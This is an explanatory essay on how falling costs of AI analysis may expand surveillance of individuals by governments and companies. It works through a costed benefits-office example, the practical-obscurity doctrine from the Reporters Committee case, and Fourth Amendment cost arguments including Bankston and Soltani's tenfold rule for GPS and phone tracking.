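# Falling costs of inference about individuals and what powerful actors do with AI

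## What it costs to judge one person, and why the cost matters

Lenders use data to judge whether an applicant will repay, benefits offices whether a claimant owes money back, and intelligence agencies whether a traveller has met someone they are watching. Studying one person closely used to take a trained employee hours, and institutions spent that time on people they had some reason to care about. Large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text that can answer questions about documents, can now read a person's file in seconds. Security researchers, lawyers and policy writers have argued that this drop in cost will change what governments and large companies do to ordinary people, even without new laws or new kinds of data. Whether they are right depends on what the cost consists of and how much of it the models remove.

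### Two meanings of "inference"

Two professions use the word "inference" for different things. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model, so by "inference costs" they mean the cost of computing. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in this sense, defining it as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input.

Lawyers use "inference" to mean a conclusion about a person. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents see the information businesses hold about them, defines it as the derivation of "information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from facts or other evidence. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and a deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), gave "married", "homeowner", "online shopper" and "likely voter" as examples. The person may never have told the business any of these things. Bonta and Lee concluded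 that Californians generally have a right to see such labels even when the business worked them out internally.

An inference about a person is a conclusion about an identifiable individual that someone draws from data, such as who the person is, whether they will repay a loan, how they vote or what they are likely to do next. It is a guess and can be wrong. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, stresses that the guess can start from data that look harmless, so nobody can tell in advance which facts to guard. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, found that European data protection law gives people control over how organisations collect and process their data but very little over how organisations evaluate it.

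The two meanings of "inference" overlap when somebody runs a model to judge a person. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, recounts a case in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a single Reddit post about a nasty intersection where the writer always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The model placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) calls the misuse of this ability "inference-based privacy violations", where "inference" has both meanings. But a caseworker can make an inference about a person from a file without running a model, and a program can run a model to translate a recipe without concluding anything about anyone. For simplicity, this section calls the engineers' process "running a model" and uses "inference" only for the judgment.

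### What goes into the price

The per-person cost is the added cost of judging one more person at a stated accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because random guessing costs almost nothing. The cost covers obtaining the data, analysing it, checking the result and acting on it.

Collecting data about people became cheap before analysing it did. Security technologist Bruce Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023) illustrates the difference with a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought. Before the internet, this meant following the person around; now phones, payment cards and apps produce the same report as a by-product. A detective hired to spy has to bug the room and listen to the conversations, which stayed expensive because somebody still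 had to make sense of them. Schneier claims that language models remove the need for a human listener because they can summarise a meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

Checking means confirming that the file belongs to the right John Smith and that the conclusion is sound. Acting means sending the letter, refusing the loan or knocking on the door, and then handling any complaint that follows. Models can help with some of this work, but whether they make it cheap is far less clear.

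Buying the software, testing it and connecting it to old databases costs about the same for a thousand files as for a million. If F is this fixed cost and c the cost per person, then judging n people costs F + n × c. Data can add to either F or c. An agency that already stores everyone's records pays almost nothing to open one more, while a buyer may pay for each record. Fixed costs are one reason the worry centres on powerful actors, meaning government bodies, large companies and other well-funded organisations that hold or can buy data on many people and can act on what they learn. They have enough files to make the fixed cost per person small.

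### Who is worth examining

An actor that weighs gain against expense will examine everyone whose expected value to it exceeds the per-person cost. Expected value is the chance that the examination turns something up, multiplied by what the actor gains if it does. Coverage is the share of a population that the actor examines. It depends on how many people have an expected value above the cost, so a lower cost can increase it.

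Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that paying an analyst to follow Ball and his family around would have been expensive "relative to the intelligence value of my life". Ball argued that the cost is effectively zero if the government has millions of automated analysts, though neither the law nor intelligence practice has changed much.

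Invented numbers show how the rule behaves. Suppose a benefits office has files on a million claimants and wants to recover overpayments of $1,000 each. From crude facts that it already knows, it can sort the list into three groups:

- 10,000 people with a one-in-two chance of owing the money, each worth $500 to the office;
- 900,000 people with a one-in-fifty chance, each worth $20;
- 90,000 people with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, each worth 10 cents.

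A caseworker spends four hours on a file at $50 an hour, so judging one person costs $200. Working through the whole list would take four million hours and cost $200 million, to recover about $23 million. The office therefore examines only the 10,000, spending $2 million to recover $5 million. No rule protects the other 990,000 people. The office leaves them alone because examining them would cost more than it would recover.

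Now a model does the whole job for 50 cents a person, which makes everybody in the $20 group worth examining. The office examines 910,000 people, raising coverage from 1% to 91%. It recovers $23 million and spends $455,000, less than a quarter of its old bill.

Coverage stays at 1% as the price falls from $200 to $21, though, and rises only when the price passes $20. An observer who saw the price drop by almost 90% with no wider use could easily conclude that price does not matter here. A real population would vary more smoothly than this one, but the effect of a price cut on coverage would still depend on how many people are worth judging only at a price slightly below the old one.

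The rule also ignores the burden on the people examined. Caseworkers examined 5,000 people who owed nothing, while the model examines 887,000. The office doesn't count their time and worry, and it doesn't count wrong accusations unless someone makes it pay for them. Because the rule includes only the office's own gains and costs, a cheap model can be worth using even if it is inaccurate. A model that missed half the overpayments would cut the value of examining a typical claimant from $20 to $10, which is still twenty times the cost.

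Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about criminals in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. If a tenth of attempted attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the takings. Their toy model of cybercrime has the same form as the office's calculation. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the upfront cost of developing it. Because tailoring an attack to one victim took human effort, attackers had to choose between tailoring one to a target such as a bank and using one crude method on millions of people. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let them do both.

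The outcome changes again if a caseworker has to confirm every result, which takes half an hour and costs $25. The cost per person rises to $25.50, and the $20 group drops out again. If the caseworker confirms only the one file in ten that the model flags, the average cost is $3 and the $20 group stays in.

| How the office judges a claimant | Cost per person | People examined | Coverage | Total spending |
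|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | $200 | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000,000 |
| Model, caseworker confirms every result | $25.50 | 10,000 | 1% | $255,000 |
| Model, caseworker confirms one in ten | $3 | 910,000 | 91% | $2,730,000 |
| Model alone | $0.50 | 910,000 | 91% | $455,000 |

So requiring checks on everyone can undo the effect of a 400-fold price cut on coverage, while requiring checks on only the flagged cases barely reduces that effect. Whether a system is worth its fixed cost also depends on the number of files. With a million files, the model improves the office's net position by about $19.5 million, enough to justify an expensive system. A small town with 10,000 files in the same proportions would gain about $195,000 and might not buy one.

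The rule treats each person separately, which probably understates the incentive to examine everyone. Data about some people improve guesses about others, and people who know they are being watched behave differently, which some actors want. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Jon Penney argue that social control is often the real purpose of AI surveillance and that the fear it spreads is "the point". An actor who wants that control gains from examining someone even when it finds nothing.

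### The argument about falling costs

In early 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fell out over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance. The quarrel brought into the open an argument that had been around for some years. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Cost, more than law or technical inability, has kept powerful actors from doing many things to most people.
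2. AI models cut that cost by orders of magnitude.
3. Powerful actors do more of a thing when its price falls.
4. The parts of the work that stay expensive will not hold them back.

Therefore practices that powerful actors now aim at a few people will reach many.

The claim about the past is that staff shortages limited the analysis of people's data. In an interview with Ezra Klein, excerpted in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), Ball recalled an intelligence agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to process what it collects in a year. Ball said the government can get commercial data on ordinary people but leaves most of it unanalysed because it lacks the staff. An older legal term, "practical obscurity", describes a related protection for information that is open in principle but hard to find. The claim applies only to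 harms limited by cost, which an actor can already do to one chosen person. A harm that nobody can yet do even once requires a new ability, which lower costs alone don't provide.

According to Schneier on Security, "actions that previously required human analysts are now automated", and Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* forecasts that a given level of AI ability will become ten times cheaper every year. Both claims are about analysis, and a tenfold cut in its cost would reduce the total cost per person tenfold only if analysis made up nearly all of it.

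Even if cost was the barrier and the models have lowered it, that only means that powerful actors could examine many more people. Klein's worry is of about this kind, that a government whose abilities change while its laws stay the same can do different things within those laws. Ball went further and described a future in which the state can enforce every law to the letter. Whether powerful actors will examine more people depends on how institutions behave. The benefits office could use its new model on its old list of 10,000 and cut its bill from $2 million to $5,000. An office with a fixed mandate or a nervous minister might do that. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect otherwise. It argues that if a model can review phone records for a small fraction of the cost, it may make sense to look at a hundred times as many, because the expense of a search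 is part of what makes it seem unreasonable and a cheap search therefore meets less resistance.

The table casts doubt on the last step. Half an hour of human time per file was enough to bring coverage back to 1%, and many official acts take longer than that.

### Other candidates for the real limit

Some critics disagree that price is what matters and point to the law instead. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life at massive scale, and that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. On this view, cheap analysis exposes a gap in the law that legislators could close. Ogbogu locates the gap in privacy statutes built around stored records, which are poorly suited to systems that can infer facts nobody recorded.

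A related view is that access to data is the main constraint, since an agency can learn nothing from a model that has no files to read. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that few federal limits govern what the US government does with data it can buy. If access is the main constraint, rules about buying and selling data matter more than the price of analysis.

Statisticians worry that mass surveillance will flag innocent people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a system that tracks 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a half-percent chance of matching each indicator, the system has around a one in ten thousand chance of flagging them. In a country of 100 million innocent people, it would flag about 10,000.

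Others look to institutions and the people in them for restraint. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay warns about falling prices, but treats the political expectation that "this is not something we do here" as the remaining barrier. It recalls the East German border guards who refused to fire on people leaving in 1989. If a state needs thousands of people to act on its inferences, some of them may refuse.

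People also disagree about whether wider coverage is bad. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that it would be good for a subway system to identify and ban its most anti-social riders, and suggests that a national face database might leave immigration officers no excuse for holding a legal resident. The benefits office could also use its model to find the underpaid people on its list, whom nobody was going to look for at $200 a file.

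## Practical obscurity: information that is open but hard to find

High cost protected most of the people on the benefits office's list. Practical obscurity is a related protection for information that is open in principle but hard to find, connect or interpret. It entered American law through a dispute over one man's criminal record.

### The Medico brothers' rap sheets

In 1978 the CBS reporter Robert Schakne and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' legal rights, asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers, William, Phillip, Samuel and Charles Medico. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. Pennsylvania's crime commission had linked the brothers' company to organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The request was made under the Freedom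 of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal agencies' records. According to The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), the FBI released William's sheet because he was dead, and released Phillip's and Samuel's when they died during the lawsuit that followed, but it refused to release the sheet of Charles, who was still alive.

The journalists asked only for matters of public record. Arrests and convictions are public events, and local courts usually keep files on them that anyone may read. A federal appeals court sided with the journalists, reasoning that the government could not claim a privacy interest in a collection of records that were public at their source.

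The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices that a person has a privacy interest in a rap sheet even if the entries on it are public somewhere. He saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. He reasoned that if the contents had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Act to get them. The FBI had such files on more than 24 million people and normally kept each one until its subject turned 80. Only three states would give a stranger a full summary of someone's crimes in that state.

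According to LLRX's *Navigating the Maze of Criminal Records Retrieval* (2001), most jurisdictions still did not let anyone search their criminal records remotely, so a researcher had to go to the courthouse. Clerks indexed the records by the defendant's name, so a misspelling or a former name could hide a conviction. A thorough search meant repeating this in every county where the person might have been in trouble. The FBI's computer removed that work because the records had to be compiled only once, not separately for each person.

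The justices then had to weigh Medico's privacy against the public's interest in the record. Stevens counted only the public's interest in learning how an agency does its job, and a list of Medico's arrests would reveal nothing directly about the congressman or the Defense Department. The FBI also could not make an exception for reporters. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told agencies that "disclosure to one is disclosure to all", so a rap sheet that went to CBS would also have to go to a nosy neighbour. The Court held that agencies may refuse all requests for private citizens' rap sheets without weighing each case. Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed with the result but not with the blanket rule.

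The ruling protected Charles Medico from CBS but not from the FBI, which could go on exchanging rap sheets with local, state and federal police. Congress had already opened them to banks, the securities industry's self-regulators and nuclear licensees. The case interpreted a statute about what agencies must disclose, so it did not limit what they may compile or read. People worried about powerful actors can use the Court's reasoning about compiled records, but the ruling itself doesn't help them.

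### What makes information obscure

Judges applied the ruling widely to freedom-of-information requests but seldom developed the idea of obscurity further. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman tried to build a general theory of it. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, define obscurity as the idea that information is safe, to some degree, when it is hard to obtain or understand. They argue that the work of finding or interpreting information deters people who don't consider it worthwhile.

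Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, list four factors and consider online information obscure if it lacks one or more of them. The last column of the table applies their list to language models, which they did not discuss.

| Factor | How information can lack it | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | No search engine lists the page | Can read through a collection that nobody has indexed |
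| Unprotected access | A password or privacy setting blocks the way | Little, unless someone uses it to break in |
| Identification | The writer uses a pseudonym | Can match details to a likely person |
| Clarity | Only insiders get the reference | Can translate and explain |

Three of the four rows concern finding or understanding information, which models do well. Passwords and closed databases remain more effective barriers, which fits the view that access to data is the main constraint.

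Hartzog and Selinger admit that obscurity never stops a competent and determined searcher. It can keep a particular secret from a curious neighbour, but a government or large company has money and skilled staff, so obscurity mostly limits how many people it investigates. An agency that would gladly spend $10,000 on one suspect may still refuse to spend $200 on each of ten million strangers.

How much a fall in cost matters depends on how people respond to it. According to *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy* (2025), people who might invade others' privacy are quite sensitive to changes in their own costs and benefits, while the effort of protecting oneself can outweigh an ordinary person's incentive to do so. If that is right, cheaper analysis will lead to more prying without much more self-protection.

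### Secrecy, anonymity and context

American judges have often treated online information as either secret or public. In *United States v. Gines-Perez*, a federal court in Puerto Rico found that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a photograph that police had downloaded from a website, even though he said the site was private and still under construction. By contrast, a New Jersey federal court found that restaurant workers who complained about their employer in an invitation-only MySpace group could expect only invited members to read it. Hartzog and Stutzman object that judges had in effect made the password the test of privacy. Obscurity comes in degrees, and a page that has no password but is known to only five people is far from public in practice.

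Anonymity is a narrower idea and means that an observer cannot tell who someone is. Charles Medico was never anonymous, since everyone in the case knew his name, but his record was obscure. A pseudonymous post, by contrast, can be easy to find and read without showing the writer's name, which a model may now be able to infer. Hartzog and Stutzman also point out that people recognise each other without names, as customers know their regular barista. An observer who learned the barista's name would still know almost nothing about the barista's life.

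The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people violate privacy when they pass on information against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, as a doctor would by telling a patient's employer about an illness. Obscurity concerns only how hard the information is to get. A surgeon should be able to open a patient's file instantly, while a stalker who spends three weeks digging up an address has done something wrong despite the difficulty. Obscurity alone therefore can't determine which uses of information are objectionable. Hartzog and Selinger accept this and present obscurity as a descriptive idea that rival theories of privacy can share.

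### Court records, podcasts and bank reports

Online court records are the closest parallel to Medico's case. In 2004 Utah's Judicial Council defended practical obscurity as part of a balance between open courts and privacy, while conceding that it might prove "a quaint, Luddite notion". The council recommended putting the records online anyway. In *Burnett v. County of Bergen*, a company wanted bulk copies of land records for a searchable database. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the county to black out the social security numbers before releasing the records, even though anyone could already read the numbers at the clerk's office. The court reasoned that a database would make the numbers easy to find.

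A New York judge objected for similar reasons when Nassau County used an online "Wall of Shame" to post the names and mugshots of people arrested for drunk driving. The judge accepted that the arrests were public record and that publicising them served a legitimate purpose, but thought the reach and permanence of internet publication went too far. In both cases the theory helps explain how already public information could do new harm.

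Podcasts are a harder case, because the speakers chose to publish. In the Complex Systems episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, host Patrick McKenzie recalled that communications staff used to script executives' every word for television but let them talk freely on podcasts, since hardly anyone would hear minute 48. Listening to a hundred one-hour episodes would cost $5,000 at the caseworker's rate of $50 an hour. McKenzie said a journalist had Hillary Clinton's whole podcast transcribed for less than a dollar. He also asked a model for every controversial thing he had ever said online, and it found a forgotten 2003 interview with a student newspaper.

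That is one test on a well-known person with a long public record, and someone with a common name and few recordings would be harder to research. Still, a show's decision not to publish a transcript no longer protects a speaker, because anyone can make one. Voters gain if a politician's old remarks become searchable, but a student who once rambled on a friend's show may lose a job over it. The theory gives no reason to treat these cases differently.

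The third case involves files that the public can't see. US banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a federal agency, when a transaction looks odd, even though the customer may have done nothing wrong. McKenzie, a podcast host, estimated that banks file about 4 million a year and that nobody reads 99.99% of them. McKenzie also recalled, from a roughly 20-year-old article in a magazine of the immigration agency ICE, that ICE agents searched the FinCEN database about a million times a year, often just to find someone's address. Taken literally, the 99.99% figure would mean that officials read only 400 reports a year, which is hard to reconcile with a million searches. It makes more sense as a guess about how few reports anyone reads without already having a name in mind.

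Hartzog and Stutzman's theory can cover such files because it treats a person as obscure to any observer who lacks, or can't make sense of, the key facts about them. By McKenzie's count, 100,000 law enforcement employees can search the database, but a customer stays obscure to them if none of them types in the customer's name. A model could read every report as it arrives, or gather everything about one disfavoured person and work out, for example, which church receives their large cash donations. *Reporters Committee* would not prevent this, since the readers would be government officials.

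It is less certain that the reports have gone unread because of cost. If an analyst spent half an hour on each one at $50 an hour, reading all 4 million would cost $100 million a year and occupy about a thousand people. The federal government could afford that. McKenzie notes that it had the capacity for only about 100 complex prosecutions a year when it set up the system around 1980, so the reports may have gone unread because no one could do much with more leads. At 50 cents a report, reading them all would cost $2 million, which would be easy to justify even if most of the leads went nowhere.

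### Is obscurity worth defending?

Critics can fairly say that obscurity was an accident. Nobody scattered paper files across county courthouses to protect privacy, and it is odd to claim a right to keep information inconvenient for other people to find. Hartzog and Stutzman reply that obscurity is a normal condition of human life. They cite the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar's estimates that a person can truly know about 150 people and recognise about 2,000, so nearly everyone is a stranger to nearly everyone else. People rely on this both online and offline.

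The reply explains why people would miss obscurity, but it doesn't establish a right to it, since people also come to rely on conditions that nobody owes them. An argument for such a right would have to rest on what obscurity lets people do, such as worship or protest without appearing on a government list. But the law often creates obstacles on purpose. A warrant makes a search slower and more expensive, and in the Supreme Court's 2012 GPS tracking case, *United States v. Jones*, concurring justices counted the expense of following a car by older methods among the public's privacy protections.

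Obscurity also protects people who commit crimes. Lovely told McKenzie that GPT-4 had found employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, discussing fraud through a Cookie Monster analogy, which a search for the word "fraud" would miss. Defenders of obscurity can answer that it only makes investigation harder, and that investigators with a real suspect can still do the work. That answer is weaker for crimes that nobody suspects. The law professor Daniel Solove has warned that searching everyone would lead to over-enforcement of petty laws, because everybody breaks some law sometimes. William Simon, in Boston Review, treats this as a slippery-slope argument, typical of a "paranoid style" in writing about privacy. The disagreement is about whether agencies with many more leads would pursue the serious ones or the easy ones.

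Journalists have the most concrete complaint. In *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, Davis (2001) argues that the Medico ruling in effect makes public records private whenever they are hard to find, and that records rarely divide neatly into those about individuals and those about government. Records of arrests that never led to a prosecution, for instance, can show how police and prosecutors use their power. In a later case, an appeals court denied a man documents he had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act years before, partly because he could not show that they were still freely available.

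Davis also repeats a puzzle from the freedom-of-information expert Harry Hammitt. A news organisation could lawfully send reporters to courthouses across the country, copy the criminal records and build the same database that the FBI would not share. This kind of obscurity favours those with bigger budgets, and cheap models would let smaller newsrooms and researchers do similar work. Lovely said that the policy analyst Matt Bruenig has used an AI coding tool to make federal labour board records publicly searchable.

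Ordinary people can gain too. The rules requiring banks to correct their errors are public, but many customers can't find or interpret them. McKenzie once wrote hundreds of letters to banks for such customers, and a model can now write such letters for anyone. The kind of redaction the New Jersey court ordered would preserve many of these benefits, because reporters can study land sales without knowing the buyers' social security numbers. Redaction wouldn't help a reporter whose story is about a particular person's record, as Schakne's was.

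Some scholars think it is too late to protect information that is already online. Hartzog and Stutzman quote the law professor Jacqueline Lipton, who wrote that once information is online "it is impossible to put the genie back in the bottle". Hartzog and Selinger respond by pointing to Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain search results about themselves removed. The original page stays online, so a determined searcher can still find it, but an employer who casually searches a name probably won't. Hartzog and Stutzman propose that courts could order similar measures in place of deletion, and that people who receive information could promise to keep it as obscure as they found it. These remedies make information harder to find, so they are far more effective against casual searchers than against an agency or company that has already copied the page and can have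 a model read the copy.

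## The cost of surveillance as a legal standard

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is the main constitutional limit on what US government agencies may find out about people. It does not bind private companies, so a lender or an advertiser can study people as closely as it likes without breaching it. It also applies to officials only when their actions count as a "search". Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search, and a judge should grant one only if there is good reason to expect evidence. The amendment doesn't require police to have any reason for using methods that don't count as searches.

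Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have mostly asked whether officials intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Watching someone in the street traditionally did not count as an intrusion, because anyone may look. This rule caused little trouble when watching a person all day took a team of officers. Judges and scholars have since argued about whether the rule should change when watching costs almost nothing, and two researchers have proposed a numerical threshold at which it should.

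### Cheap tracking and lost protections

Judge Richard Posner (2007) set out the argument about cost in *United States v. Garcia*, though it did not affect the outcome of the case. Police in a rural Wisconsin county suspected Bernardo Garcia of making methamphetamine. Without a warrant, they attached a GPS tracker costing a couple of hundred dollars under the bumper of the car he was driving. The record of the car's travels led them to a tract of land where they found drug-making equipment.

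In United States v. Garcia (2007), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that using a GPS tracker was not a search because it replaced following a car on public roads, which is not a search. But following cars was too expensive to do to everyone, and the new devices made "wholesale surveillance" possible. Posner imagined police fixing trackers to thousands of cars at random and using "digital search techniques" to pick out suspicious driving. He wrote that it would be premature to treat such a programme as merely an efficient alternative to hiring 10 million officers to tail every car, but also that the Fourth Amendment could not require police to stay as inefficient as they were in the eighteenth century. Garcia lost because the county's police tracked only people they already suspected, and the court left open whether mass tracking would be a search.

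*Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), by the law professor Harry Surden, explains how people could lose a protection without anyone noticing. A structural constraint is a physical or technical obstacle that protects people by making an act difficult or expensive, without any law forbidding it. Some of these obstacles, such as fences, are deliberate, while others, which Surden calls latent, are by-products of the state of technology. In 2007 nobody needed a law to stop strangers from sequencing a person's DNA to look for disease risks, because sequencing cost too much. Surden argues that such a cost works much like a legal right, because lawyers often define a right by what other people must refrain from doing, and the cost made them refrain.

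A law makes an act punishable but leaves it possible, and it stays in force until somebody repeals it. A latent constraint prevents nearly all of the unwanted acts, but it stops working once their cost falls far enough, without a vote or a debate. Surden calls this a "rights-shift". The invented benefits office left most claimants alone until the price per claimant fell below what each one was worth to the office.

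Surden also has a better answer than Hartzog and Stutzman did to the complaint that obscurity was an accident. He agrees that nobody designed most of these protections. But lawmakers have no reason to ban an act that hardly ever happens, so the absence of a law does not show they found the act acceptable. He asks them to decide, for each lost cost, whether a law should replace it. The law could be narrower, since the cost blocked harmless and useful searches along with the objectionable ones.

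### How judges restore the balance

Surden was writing for policymakers, but the law professor Orin Kerr (2011) argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that judges had been making similar corrections for decades. In what Kerr calls equilibrium adjustment, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and to loosen them when a new tool makes it much harder. Kerr compares the justices to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed. As a starting point, he imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools.

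Cars are his main example of loosening. Before cars, smugglers had to carry goods slowly and more or less in the open. Cars let them lock the goods in a trunk and drive for hours, and the Court came to allow police to search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to expect evidence inside.

Two cases about beepers, radio transmitters that help officers follow a car or a container, show the tightening. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that following a beeper along public roads was not a search, since officers could have watched the car themselves. The defendant warned that this would permit round-the-clock surveillance of anyone, and the justices replied that they could consider "dragnet" methods if they appeared. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a home required a warrant. In Kerr's reading, the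 two rulings left police with the powers they had before beepers existed.

The criminal law scholar Christopher Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that equilibrium adjustment doesn't easily explain many of the Court's cases and gives little help with the hardest current ones. The second objection matters more for cheap surveillance, because a judge can use the theory to decide which way to move the rules, but not how much police power must change before the rules should move at all.

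In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had conducted a search when it tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for five justices relied on the fact that agents had physically attached a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, relied on how long the tracking lasted and how little it cost. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

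Alito thought people could still expect short periods of monitoring on public streets. He did not say how long monitoring could last before it became a search, only that four weeks was too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had also joined Scalia, agreed that long tracking invades privacy and added that even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. So five justices accepted that watching someone's public movements for a month could be a search, even though watching them for an afternoon was not. None of them estimated what either would cost. The scholar Stephen Henderson called Alito's concurrence "an empirical opinion without any empirics".

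### The price of a month's tracking

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated the cost of different methods of tracking a person. According to Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, the idea came from a congressional hearing at which Representative Gowdy asked how GPS tracking differs from following someone down the street.

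"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" estimates the cost of tracking a vehicle as in *Jones*, where federal agents secretly and continuously followed one through cities and suburbs. The estimate includes costs that each investigation adds, such as pay, fuel and service fees, but not equipment that agents reuse. An average FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $50 an hour. To follow a driver without being noticed, agents surround the car with five vehicles so that one of them can always take the next turn. With one agent in each vehicle and $5 an hour to run it, this costs $275 an hour, day and night.

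A beeper cuts the team to two agents in one car, but they still have to drive within a few miles of the target the whole time. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and an hour to remove, and its service fee is about $40 a month. Phone companies can locate a customer's phone remotely, and for 28 days they charged from $30 at Sprint to $2,800 at T-Mobile. The last column below divides $10 million by each price.

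| Method | Work required | Cost for one person over 28 days | People tracked for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-car pursuit | Five agents at all times | $184,800 | 54 |
| Beeper | Two agents at all times | $70,760 | 141 |
| GPS device | Four agent-hours and a monthly fee | $240 | 41,667 |
| Cheapest phone company | A monthly fee | $30 | 333,333 |

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb based on these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and is therefore a search. Following someone with five cars costs about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so the rule does not treat using the beeper as a search, and neither did the Court in *Knotts*. The beeper costs about 295 times as much as a GPS device, so the rule treats GPS tracking as a search, as the Court did in *Jones*.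 They also argue that any technology for tracking whole populations would meet the test, because the cost per person approaches zero as the number of people grows.

The FBI's experience supports the claim that cheap tools lead to more surveillance. After *Jones*, the bureau said it had to get warrants for about 3,000 active GPS devices or switch them off. Following 3,000 people in person would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed, so most of that tracking could not have happened without GPS.

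But 3,000 devices is also a small number. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, running that many all year would cost about $9.4 million, roughly half a percent of what the FBI paid its agents, so the bureau could have afforded many more. It may have run out of suspects worth tracking or staff to review the results.

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of acquiring the locations but not the cost of reviewing them. This hardly matters for the five cars, since agents see where the suspect goes as they follow, but it matters a great deal for phone records. If an analyst spends four hours at $50 an hour on each person's month of movements, as the invented caseworker did on each claimant's file, the $30 record costs $230, and $10 million covers about 43,000 people instead of 333,000. If a model does the review for 50 cents, the record costs $30.50, and $10 million covers about 328,000 people.

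Four hours may be an overestimate, because ordinary software could already pick out everyone who had been near a certain address. It is harder to work out from a month of movements whether someone is having an affair, changing jobs or organising a strike. The 2014 figure in the table's last row includes no cost for this kind of analysis, and AI models have since brought the actual cost much closer to zero.

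### Testing the tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani concede that their threshold, a factor of ten, is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because its meaning is indisputable and courts could apply it easily. The choice makes little difference in the two cases they set out to explain, since any threshold between three and 290 would separate the beeper from the GPS device over 28 days.

The threshold matters more for short operations, because fitting and removing a device costs $200 of agents' time however briefly it runs. By their figures, a GPS device becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours. Under a strict version of the rule, police would need a warrant to track a car for a whole day but not for an afternoon. The rule would supply the kind of line Alito wanted, though the exact hour would depend on agents' pay and the terms of a service contract.

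The result also depends on which technique a judge uses for comparison. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology. They put GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, so they compare both with beepers. If they had compared phone tracking with GPS, the cheapest carrier's $30 would have been only eight times less than the $240 for GPS, and phone tracking would have been allowed without a warrant. They cite Kerr's view that courts may use any reference point before the technological change. That is sensible, but it gives judges back some of the freedom that a numerical rule was meant to remove.

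Gradual declines in cost are a harder problem. If police adopted four new tools in succession, each 2.6 times cheaper than the one before, as the beeper was than the five cars, tracking would end up more than 40 times cheaper without any single tenfold drop. A court could compare the newest tool with the oldest, but then nearly every modern police method would be a search, since computers have made most office work more than ten times cheaper than it was with paper files.

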